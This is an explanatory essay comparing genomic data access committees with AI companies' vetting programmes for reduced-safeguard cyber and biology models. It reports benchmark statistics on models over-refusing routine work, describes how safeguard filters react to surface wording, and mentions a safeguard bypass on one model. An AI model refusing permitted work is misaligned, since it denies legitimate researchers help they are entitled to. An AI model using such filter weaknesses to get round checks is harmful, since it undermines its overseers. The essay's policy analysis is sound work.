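# Vetting Who May Use AI Models With Reduced Safeguards: Lessons From Genomic Data Access Committees

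## Data access committees and restricted AI models

A data access committee (DAC) is the person or group that decides which researchers may use a sensitive research dataset, usually one that pairs people's genomes with their health information. DACs are part of a system called controlled access, in which an archive releases data only to applicants who have passed a review and signed terms of use. Genomic archives have worked this way since 2007.

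AI companies have more recently built something similar, called trusted access programmes. These give vetted applicants either a model that the public cannot use or a model with reduced safeguards, which refuses or blocks fewer requests in one domain but keeps its other limits. The domains are mainly computer security and biology, where much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a defender asking how a piece of malware survives a reboot types much the same question as someone who wants to write malware.

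Genomic data access committees have nearly twenty years' more experience of vetting applicants than AI companies do, and their procedures, delays and mistakes are on the public record. Whether an AI company can learn from that record depends on how similar the two vetting systems are, starting with what each one protects.

### How model safeguards work, and whom they block

Companies use several layers of safeguards to stop AI models from helping with dangerous requests. Developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests. A separate small AI system, called a classifier, checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and flags or blocks those that look risky. A provider can also set the classifier to send flagged requests to a weaker model, which still answers the user but is less able to help with anything dangerous. Companies also place limits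 on accounts.

These layers block a good deal of legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that lets a model open files and run tools), using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that were current in mid-2026. Fourteen experts wrote 61 "Routine" tasks adapted from published research and 46 "Red-Team" tasks, which were invented scenarios with a hazard hidden in the attached data. Across the combinations, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks. Most refusals came from the outer filter. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%.

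In one routine task, a user wants peptides that bind a cobra toxin, a step towards an antivenom, and the word "toxin" could trigger a filter. In one Red-Team task, a user wants help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is toxic. Across the 16 configurations, refusals of routine and Red-Team tasks rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues take as a sign that the filters react to surface wording. The test is a little hard on the filters because its writers kept obvious warning words out of the Red-Team tasks, while the routine tasks contain many. However, a real attacker would also leave those words out.

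*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 single questions and found that most answered more than 98% of the benign ones. Over-refusal was concentrated in a handful of heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of correctly refusing risky questions (96.4%) and the lowest rate of answering benign ones (76.3%). Its mistakes clustered in topics close to the boundary between benign and risky, such as virology and biosafety. These results conflict less with the other benchmark's than they appear to, because *BioTIER* measures one question at a time, whereas a refusal at any step of a long task can make the whole task fail.

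The best evidence on security work comes from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague non-answers as refusals, and 43.8% of those about system hardening, the routine work of closing security holes before anyone uses them. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had authority to do the work, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the claim of authority, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

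Those percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but a model still cannot verify a claim of authority typed into a prompt, and attackers type the same claims. One response is to judge requests better. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing each prompt along several dimensions of attack and defence instead of refusing by topic. The other is to check the person outside the conversation and then treat that person's requests differently. Wintermute and colleagues also favour some of this, arguing that a consumer assistant and a platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

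### Controlled access to genomic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has run the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) since 2007. The archive grew out of genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of thousands of people to find variants associated with a disease. These data are expensive to collect and useful to many researchers outside the team that collected them, so NIH wanted them shared.

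Consent is the first reason not to post genomic data online. People gave their DNA to a particular study on particular terms, with some agreeing to any health research and others only to work on one disease. Each set of terms becomes a data use limitation, a restriction on what anyone may later do with the data. NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009) explains that dbGaP sorts the participants of each study into consent groups, and a committee approves access group by group. A researcher whose project fits only one group's terms gets only that group's data.

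The second reason is privacy. A genome can identify its owner, and nobody can change it after a leak. NIH's model contract for users, reposted as Law Insider's *Model Data Use Certification Agreement* (2023), notes that the data may reveal information such as disease risk, family relationships and ancestry.

At first NIH treated pooled figures, such as the share of patients in a study who carry each variant, as safe for open release. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that they were not. Suppose an attacker already has a person's genotype and wants to know whether that person was in the pool. At each position *j* in the genome, the attacker computes

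D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

where Y_j is the person's own frequency of a variant (0, ½ or 1), Pop_j is its frequency in a comparable reference population, and M_j is its frequency in the pool. A positive value means that the person lies nearer to the pool than to the population. One position proves almost nothing. Averaged over hundreds of thousands of positions, the lean becomes unmistakable, even where the person supplied less than a thousandth of the DNA in the mixture. If the pool consists of patients, membership gives away a diagnosis. NIH took pooled results off the open web that year and put most of them back in 2018, having concluded that the risk was small for most studies. Today NIH lists dbGaP's summary data as open and requires an application for data on individuals.

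The European system is looser. The European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA), which opened in 2008, stores the data but does not decide who gets them. According to EGA's *What is a DAC?*, requests go to the data controller, the party that European privacy law holds responsible for the data. Each dataset has one policy, which is assigned to one committee, but a committee may oversee many datasets, in one case more than 400. A committee can be a single person. If a committee stops responding, EGA looks for another contact and withdraws the dataset if it can't find one.

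UK Biobank, by contrast, is a single resource with one body that decides who may use it. It recruited about half a million volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, links their genomes to their health records, and has taken applications from researchers since 2012. In recent years it has moved users from downloads towards a trusted research environment, a secure computing platform where researchers analyse data without taking copies.

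Generative AI has already complicated this system, because a model trained on controlled data can memorise some of the data and leak them later. Sharing the model may therefore mean sharing the data. The CITI Program, a research-ethics training provider, reported in 2025 that NIH had temporarily stopped researchers from sharing or keeping generative models built on controlled-access genomic data while it asked for public comment.

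### Two requests, step by step

Requests for dbGaP data come from researchers in fairly senior permanent posts. The researcher logs in, creates a project, picks the consent groups and writes a research use statement and a shorter summary for lay readers. The statement can be at most 2,000 characters and covers the aims, the study design, the analysis and how the work fits the data use limitations. The form also names collaborators at the same institution and a senior computing official who can vouch for the institution's security. Collaborators elsewhere must file separate requests. Some datasets also require a letter from the institution's ethics board.

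The system then sends the request to the signing official, the person who can bind the institution, who either co-signs it or sends it back. Once co-signed, the request goes to the committee. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, the committee checks it against NIH policy, any programme rules and the limitations on the dataset. Members may ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or if the research might stigmatise a group. They can approve the request, reject it or return it for revision. NCBI's guidance from 2017 put the average review at two weeks, not counting the wait for the signing official. Common grounds for rejection include an unsuitable ethics letter, a purpose that does not match the consent terms, and form-filling errors, such as a researcher naming himself as his own signing official.

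As part of the application, the researcher and the institution sign the data use agreement, a contract that sets out security duties and forbidden uses. After approval, the researcher can download the encrypted files. Access lasts one year. Before it ends, the researcher must report on progress and either renew or close the project. Closing it requires the signing official to confirm that the institution has destroyed the data.

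People usually apply for trusted access after a legitimate request is blocked, for example one from a biologist or a security analyst. OpenAI's notice, as Wintermute and colleagues recorded it, includes the words "limited access to this content for safety reasons". In outline, the user or the user's employer then applies to the company, goes through an identity check (part of what banks call "know your customer") and describes the intended work. If the company approves, it changes a setting on the account, and nothing leaves its servers. The user sends the request again and the filter lets it through. If the provider stores prompts and answers (data retention), it can look for misuse afterwards, and it can switch the setting off.

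Tiers and eligibility rules differ between programmes, and companies largely set them as they see fit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists the lack of any binding verification regime for model access among the gaps regulators have left.

### Where the comparison comes from

The idea of giving people supervised access to an AI system is older than trusted access programmes. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems, mostly through cloud services, instead of handing them over. The comparison with genomic archives came later, from people concerned mainly with what happens when developers do hand their systems over.

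At a National Academies workshop in April 2025, Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that biological AI should be open by default, with controlled-access repositories for the exceptions where someone has identified a specific biosecurity risk (Gitter, *Disseminating biological AI models*, 2025). He thought existing services, such as the gated downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, were already quite good, but he warned that controlled access needs more upkeep than open release. He also suggested that some risks call for action much earlier, up to not doing the research at all, according to the workshop's record (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025).

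In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) discuss open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download and alter. For models that are too dangerous to release openly but valuable to science, they propose verified-access programmes that allow only credentialed researchers to download them, and they cite the genomic archives dbGaP and UK Biobank as examples to draw on. They say such archives ensure that only trusted users get access, though no archive can guarantee this.

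The most developed proposal, which Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and others published in *Science* in February 2026, concerns data. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, trace it to the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts newly created pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them.

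| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None; monitoring optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and rate limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between hosts, persist outside them or escape detection | Accredited identity |
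| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use, in a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential human pandemic viruses worse than the known strains | Screening in advance, in a trusted research environment |

The case for restricting data rests on experiments with models whose developers had withheld viral data from training. Evo 2, a model of genome sequences trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, predicted the fitness of human viruses poorly. When some of the paper's authors trained it further on human-infecting viruses, it improved, including at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity. These results support the lower data levels better than the top ones. The top levels assume that laboratory measurements of how a virus behaves improve a model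 much more than sequences alone do, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. They write that the levels will need revision if that approach generalises. They also treat NIH's own committees partly as a warning, citing slow and seemingly arbitrary decisions.

None of this is about relaxing a chatbot's refusals. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says the worry behind the data levels is not off-the-shelf ChatGPT or Claude. Carter and Butchello's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, is closer to that subject. It cites the rules on human genome data as a precedent, but it would let developers vet users less strictly for tools that stay on the developer's servers than for tools that users download, because the developer can monitor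 use and keep the guardrails in place. The proposal by Marshall and colleagues is the closest to relaxing refusals, though it is not modeled on genomic archives. They want models to answer ordinary biology questions for everyone, refuse a narrow set of catastrophic questions for nearly everyone, and open a middle band of dual-use research to verified scientists.

Applying the comparison to a hosted model extends it beyond the use its proponents had in mind. Hosting does make oversight easier in one respect, because an AI company can see each request as it arrives and can reverse its decision to grant access at any time. A dbGaP committee decides whether to release files, and after that it depends largely on the researcher's honesty and the institution's care.

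In other respects the AI reviewer has the harder job. A genomic committee checks whether a stated purpose falls within the participants' consent, a written limit that somebody else has set. An AI model has no consenting participants, and the people at risk are strangers who might be harmed in an attack, so the company has to write the limit as well as apply it. A refused applicant may also find a substitute for the model, whereas a genome archive often holds data that no other source will release. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download for free, gave substantive answers to 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky questions. The benchmark did not grade those answers for accuracy, and the strongest hosted models can do things that the free ones cannot, so vetting still has some value. But it denies a refused applicant only the capabilities that the restricted model has beyond the best model available without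 vetting, and that difference changes with every release.

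## What an approval unlocks

An approved dbGaP request gives a researcher the files for particular consent groups for one year. By contrast, an AI company's approval may make a publicly available model refuse fewer requests, give access to a model that the public cannot use, or do both. The same approval can also have different effects on two models from the same company.

### What "switching off safeguards" can mean

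People use "reduced safeguards" for at least four different arrangements. In the mildest, an approved user works with the same general-purpose model as everyone else, but the company loosens its safeguards in one domain. The company can do much of this without changing the model. Most of the refusals that Wintermute and colleagues recorded came from a filter outside the model, so a company could remove them by changing only the filter.

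A company can also train a separate model for specialist work and let it answer more freely, as OpenAI has done with GPT-5.6 Cyber. The user then gets a model that may be better at the work as well as less likely to refuse it.

Approval can also unlock an unreleased model, which gives users more capability, though the model may still refuse some requests. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. Loosening the filter on a public model, by contrast, does not make it more capable.

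None of the programmes described here removes every limit. OpenAI says its cyber programme keeps some safeguards and some refusals, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to the people the company approves.

These arrangements carry different risks. Loosening the filter on a model helps an attacker little if free alternatives are just as capable. Access to a much stronger model may help an attacker a lot even if most of the filter stays in place, because some harmful work looks like ordinary programming.

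### Anthropic's cyber programmes

Anthropic began with an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

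An attacker could use the same ability, so Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that could fix what it found. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined at the launch, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By July, Anthropic was expanding the project to about 200 organisations, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026).

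Glasswing gave its members a stronger model. Alongside it, Anthropic ran the original Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards, and so fewer refusals, on Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, less capable models that the public could already use. Anthropic kept the two grants separate for the first six months. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic explained that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-class models. It planned to offer these models' abilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks.

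Anthropic merged the two schemes on 6 October 2026. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models as well as Opus and Sonnet. The table below follows the rules in *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

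| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, building detection tools, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
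| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users per approval | No default limit for organisations; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Every tier has the same models, so moving up a tier changes the work a user can do with them. An independent researcher who hunts for bugs can now apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan and, if approved, use a Mythos model. Six months earlier, Anthropic had offered that class of model to about 50 organisations.

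Access to the higher tiers depends on the kind of testing an applicant does. Anthropic tells most operators of critical infrastructure to apply for Defense Access, because running a power grid does not in itself require the ability to attack one. Specialized Access, which Anthropic grants in consultation with the US government, also includes the existing Glasswing members. Their project aimed to secure widely used software, which is broader than the tier's stated purpose of testing critical systems.

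Every tier prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request in which the user states a malicious intent. A denial-of-service attack is not an approved use of Claude even if a client has given permission for it.

The grant is also limited to the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester who asks about biological viruses meets the same safeguards as before. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some refusals and blocks even on permitted security work while it reduces its classifiers' mistakes.

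An approval applies to one organisation's account, and the organisation has some control over who uses it. Larger customers assign access by role or workspace, while on the smaller Team plan every user gets it. In the two higher tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team named in its application, and if it exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, every workspace there loses access until the organisation is back within the limit. This resembles the dbGaP form on which a researcher names collaborators, except that Anthropic can enforce the limit in software.

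By default, members may use the programme only for their own organisation's security. They need a second approval for each service or product they provide to clients. A security firm can apply to have its own staff use Claude on a client's behalf if the client sees only reviewed results. It cannot yet offer a product through which clients send their own prompts to the model, because one approved firm could then pass its access to thousands of people whom Anthropic had never checked.

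Glasswing is the best evidence so far that such access is useful to defenders. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws counted so far are critical or high in severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times greater, since the partner figures come from a survey of only some members. But the partners were mostly established organisations that Anthropic had selected, so their results are little evidence of how often the broader group now eligible will misuse a restricted model.

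### OpenAI's cyber tiers

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix has closed a security hole. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and developing exploits. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to organisations, with exceptions for a few individuals.

Unlike Anthropic's tiers, these differ in the models they affect, as OpenAI's compatibility list shows:

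| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

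Blue therefore loosens safeguards only on the older or less powerful general-purpose models. A Blue member can use GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest public models, but will get the same refusals as any other customer. Red also loosens safeguards on the Astra models and gives access to a specialist model. An older specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, remains available only to organisations that already have it, and OpenAI will remove it from its developer interface in February 2027.

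Daybreak is off by default, so approval alone changes nothing that a user would notice. An administrator first enables it for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user then turns on a switch before making a request. Software that calls the models directly can specify the tier in each request. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a program that leaves out this setting gets standard safeguards, whereas with earlier models it got the highest tier its owner held.

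That small change in the default reduces accidental use. A security analyst spends much of the day on work that no filter would block. While the setting is off, a stolen session or a faulty automated task does not automatically get the looser model. Anthropic's access, by contrast, turns on automatically after approval on its individual and Team plans. A genomic archive has no real equivalent to either arrangement once it has released its files, because the researcher can open them for a permitted or a forbidden analysis.

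OpenAI also limits approved organisations to internal use of Daybreak, so they may not resell it, build it into a product or give customers access to it. They may test someone else's systems only with explicit authorisation.

### Biology programmes

OpenAI offers several kinds of access for biology, which are less clearly separated than the cyber tiers. One gives vetted organisations access to its mainline models for biological work. The contract terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* define this access by purpose, allowing the legitimate research that the organisation described in its application. This may include vaccine development, genomics, clinical work, supervised teaching and even vetting investments in life-science companies.

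The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is more explicit about how the models behave. OpenAI offers the program to selected institutions with service contracts and lets its models give them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. The models still block answers associated with weapons or other acute dangers. For example, a vaccine laboratory might get fuller help with an experiment on a pathogen but be refused if it asked about turning the pathogen into a weapon.

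GPT-Rosalind is a separate specialist model that OpenAI introduced in April 2026 to support research in biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments), according to *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI offers it to companies after a governance review, and to government and public-health teams through a separate reviewed route. The *Rosalind Biodefense Program* provides free use for defensive projects, such as modelling epidemics and watching for outbreaks. OpenAI directs organisations that need its "most bio-capable models" to Rosalind rather than the mainline programme. An institution with fewer refusals on a mainline model may therefore still not have the best model for its work.

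Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists than to security workers. Its August 2026 announcement *Expanding support for scientists* said that Claude Fable, which the public can use, would continue to block professional queries about biology and drug development. Researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use the less capable Opus models for now. Anthropic was also working with the US government on a promised programme to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. This was still much less than the published tiers and open application form that security workers got in October. Biologists cannot avoid the restriction by joining the Cyber Verification Program, because all its tiers keep the biology safeguards.

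### How model access differs from a dataset

Like approvals for genomic data, these grants cover stated purposes and named organisations, exclude outsiders, and come in levels, but what they give access to is less familiar.

NIH can withdraw a researcher's permission, but it cannot retrieve files the researcher has already downloaded. An AI company can stop the next request, whether from one customer or from everybody. In mid-2026, US restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers. The restrictions came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to the technology news site digit.fyi. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 broadly. It could at first restore Mythos 5 only to a group of US organisations, after government approval on 26 June, while other Glasswing partners waited.

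The speed of that withdrawal is an advantage over genomic archives, but the withdrawal also cut off defenders who had broken no rule, in the middle of their work. A geneticist with the files on a university server would not have lost the use of them overnight.

A company that cuts off a user's access to a model can prevent further help, but it also can't take back the answers the model has already given. The closest genomic counterpart in this respect is UK Biobank's research platform, where researchers take away results but not the data. Those results are usually pooled findings about many people, which carry little risk in most studies. A user of a restricted model can take away something dangerous in itself, such as a working exploit or a method for making a virus spread more easily.

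Instant revocation is worth more in cyber programmes than in biology, because security answers often become less dangerous once somebody reports the flaw and it is fixed. For example, the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux have repaired the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so an exploit for one of those flaws now works only on machines whose owners have not updated. Developers can't issue an update that makes a biological method harmless, so a single answer could remain hazardous for decades.

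The people at risk are different too. A genomic committee can base its limits on the participants' consent, even though a genome also reveals information about relatives who never consented.

In penetration testing, the system owner's permission plays a similar role. A bank that hires a firm to attack its network has agreed to the attack and can set its terms. But the AI company often has to take the firm's word that it has permission. The permission also covers only the bank. An exploit that the model writes for a flaw in the Linux kernel might work on millions of other machines whose owners haven't agreed to anything. Biology lacks even this partial consent, because nobody can give permission on behalf of the people who might catch an engineered virus.

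The risk from a dataset is also fairly stable after release. It can rise when someone invents a better way to analyse the data, as Homer and colleagues did for pooled figures in 2008, but the files stay as they were when the committee considered them. An approval for a model, however, may come to cover something much more powerful than the reviewer had in mind.

In October, Anthropic promised each tier of its programme the current models and "new models moving forward". The Mythos model available then was 5.1. By the end of November, Mythos 5.2 was available in every tier, and verified security teams in the US public sector could use it on a cloud service built for government, as Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced. The dbGaP equivalent would be an approval that covered datasets NIH had not yet collected.

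A new model can be far more capable than the one before it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported that the model substantially outperformed its next-best, Claude Opus 4.6, on tests such as CyberGym, a benchmark of security skills. Suppose a company approves a security team for reduced refusals on a model that cannot break into a well-secured network, and the company's next model can. If the approval carries over, the team gets reduced refusals on the stronger model without anyone reviewing whether it should.

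OpenAI's Blue tier avoids this for now. Its members get reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol but standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI is working on extending Blue's reduced refusals to GPT-6 Astra. Red members already have reduced refusals on both Astra models.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for its approach. Attackers will not wait for a committee's approval to try a new model, and software defenders who have to reapply after every release could spend much of the year a version behind. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw an approval at any time. But that power is only useful if someone reconsiders existing members when the model changes, and automatic access removes the obvious occasion for that review.

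The one-year term of a dbGaP approval suits data that stay the same. A year is too long for models. Mythos Preview was new in April 2026, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 by the end of November. It would make more sense to require a new review whenever there is a large gain in ability and let minor updates through automatically. OpenAI already does roughly this with GPT-6 Cyber. An organisation with Daybreak Red gets GPT-5.6 Cyber automatically but needs OpenAI's approval again before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

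## Checking who the applicant is

A reviewer can check five things about an applicant before considering what the applicant wants to do. The first two are identity (whether the person or organisation on the form is real and is the one applying) and affiliation (whether the applicant belongs to the institution named on the form). The other three are competence (whether the applicant can do the work properly), security (whether the applicant's accounts and computers keep other people out), and good faith (whether the applicant intends to do what the form describes and nothing more harmful).

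The term "verification" often covers five separate things: an applicant's identity, affiliation, research record, computer security and good faith. A passport check establishes only identity, and a professor could pass checks on the first four and still mean to do harm. Good faith matters most, but no document can prove it. Genomic committees and AI companies both end up inferring it from the other four and from how much the applicant has to lose.

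### What genomic committees ask for

NIH leaves most of the checking to the applicant's employer. dbGaP accepts requests from outside NIH only if the applicant is a tenure-track professor, a senior scientist or someone of equivalent standing. Applicants log in through eRA Commons, NIH's grant management system, and can request data only if their institution has registered them there as principal investigators.

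The institution holds the approval almost as much as the researcher does. dbGaP makes the institution's signing official and IT director ultimately responsible for enforcing proper use and security, so a researcher who changes jobs must close the project and apply again from the new institution. Transferring a project to a colleague at the same institution is much easier. The signing official certifies the transfer, and the committee gets an email about it.

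The rule on senior posts is a rough test of competence. It also selects people with a career to lose, so the committee has some reason to expect good behaviour. The rule disadvantages junior researchers, who can work with the data only under a senior colleague's request.

European committees have less to rely on when checking applicants. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and Dove (2024) describe the committees' main duty as admitting only "bona fide researchers" whose work fits the participants' consent. EGA's *Best Practices* suggests testing whether an applicant is bona fide by looking for an institutional email address, searching for the person on PubMed (an index of biomedical papers), ResearchGate or LinkedIn, and confirming that the organisation exists and still employs them. EGA acknowledges that no procedural standards apply across committees.

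For *Who should have access to genomic data* (2016), Mahsa Shabani and colleagues held 20 semi-structured interviews with committee members and other experts about how committees judge applicants' qualifications. The interviewees thought checking qualifications was necessary because applicants should be trustworthy, have some expertise or experience, and know the rules and concerns around genomic data. But they described the criteria as fragmented and at times poorly defined. Shabani and colleagues call for agreed qualification criteria and common ways of verifying where an applicant works.

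Twenty interviews can't show how often a vague criterion leads to a wrong decision, and the article is ten years old. But EGA's suggested checks could clearly go wrong. A PubMed search favours people who publish, so a university epidemiologist will pass easily, while a search for an equally capable statistician at a small company may find nothing.

Committees tolerate such a loose test partly because they have rarely seen it fail. *Genomic data sharing* (Shabani, 2016) summarised a companion paper, also based on 20 interviews, in which very few respondents had reported an actual violation and committee members did not want heavier oversight. The same respondents thought that committees had limited means of checking whether researchers kept to their agreements, so some violations may have gone unnoticed. In any case, this record should not reassure an AI company much, because a model that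 writes working exploits is far more useful than a genome archive to someone who wants to hurt strangers.

### What AI companies ask for

Some applicants to AI companies have no employer to vouch for them, so Anthropic first checks their identity. An individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Its application must come from an owner or administrator of the account, so a junior employee can't enrol the whole company.

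For Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, applicants then describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic lists no proof of skill for this tier. It does for Red Team Access, the tier that covers penetration testing and exploit writing, and the proof depends on who is applying:

- A testing firm needs one of four things in its own name: a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws; authority to issue CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams; or a recognised testing accreditation.
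- A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a recent client reference, test report or statement of work.
- A company's in-house team must prove that the company has a real security programme, for instance with an audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It names its lead, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and shows certificates, public research or a redacted test report.

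A CVE credit is evidence of skill, and it shows that the firm has at least once reported a flaw it could have exploited or sold. Neither regime has much better evidence of good faith. A patient attacker could earn a credit by reporting a minor flaw, though that takes time and leaves a name on record.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is stricter than the European guidance, which suggests checking LinkedIn.

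Security rests partly on the applicant's word. An organisation seeking Red Team Access must attest, among other things, that it uses phishing-resistant logins, controls its staff's devices, limits outgoing network traffic and runs background checks. Anthropic's developer console enforces some rules by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply, but it can't verify that the organisation ran background checks. Those checks matter because the documents Anthropic asks for cover only the organisation and the person applying. In a full Red Team group of 75, the other 74 get in on their employer's word, much as a dbGaP collaborator does.

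From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant logins from organisations in the lowest tier, Defense Access, and will no longer let them use long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model.

OpenAI's process for individuals is similar. Applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI weighs identity and trust checks, the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. It checks identity through a company called Persona. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey or return to ordinary access, according to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. For large companies, OpenAI may vet the organisation instead of checking each person's ID.

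Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the identity check from the hardware key. The identity check links a real person to the account once, at the start. The key protects the account at every later login, because an attacker who has tricked a member out of a password still needs the physical device. The key makes the account more secure but doesn't show whether the member is honest.

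The table sets the three programmes side by side.

| | dbGaP | Anthropic's cyber programme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | NIH account set up through the employer | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie; registration number for organisations | ID check for individuals; whole-organisation vetting for some companies |
| Affiliation | Employer's registration and signing official | Company email address; application by an account owner or administrator | Whole-organisation vetting for some companies |
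| Competence | Senior post | No proof for Defense Access; certificates, credits or accreditation for Red Team | Judged partly by what the applicant could add to security |
| Security | IT director answers for it | Attested controls, some enforced by software | Hardware key for individuals |
| Good faith | Institution's backing and signed terms | Track record, background checks, confirmation that tests are authorised | "Trust verification" and risk |

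The biggest difference is who checks the applicant. NIH mostly trusts institutions to know their own people. AI companies do more of the checking themselves for individuals and small firms, but when a large employer applies, they rely more on the employer, as NIH does with institutions.

### Who should vouch, and for what

Some researchers think AI companies should rely on institutions much more. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three layers of control for hosted biological AI tools, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. In the first layer, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the researcher's identity, vouches for the proposed use and checks government exclusion lists, such as the US sanctions list. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust, and might consider whether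 they have a biosafety committee, federal research funding or a clean record. It would require more of institutions for more dangerous tools. The other two layers are screening the tool's outputs and monitoring for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

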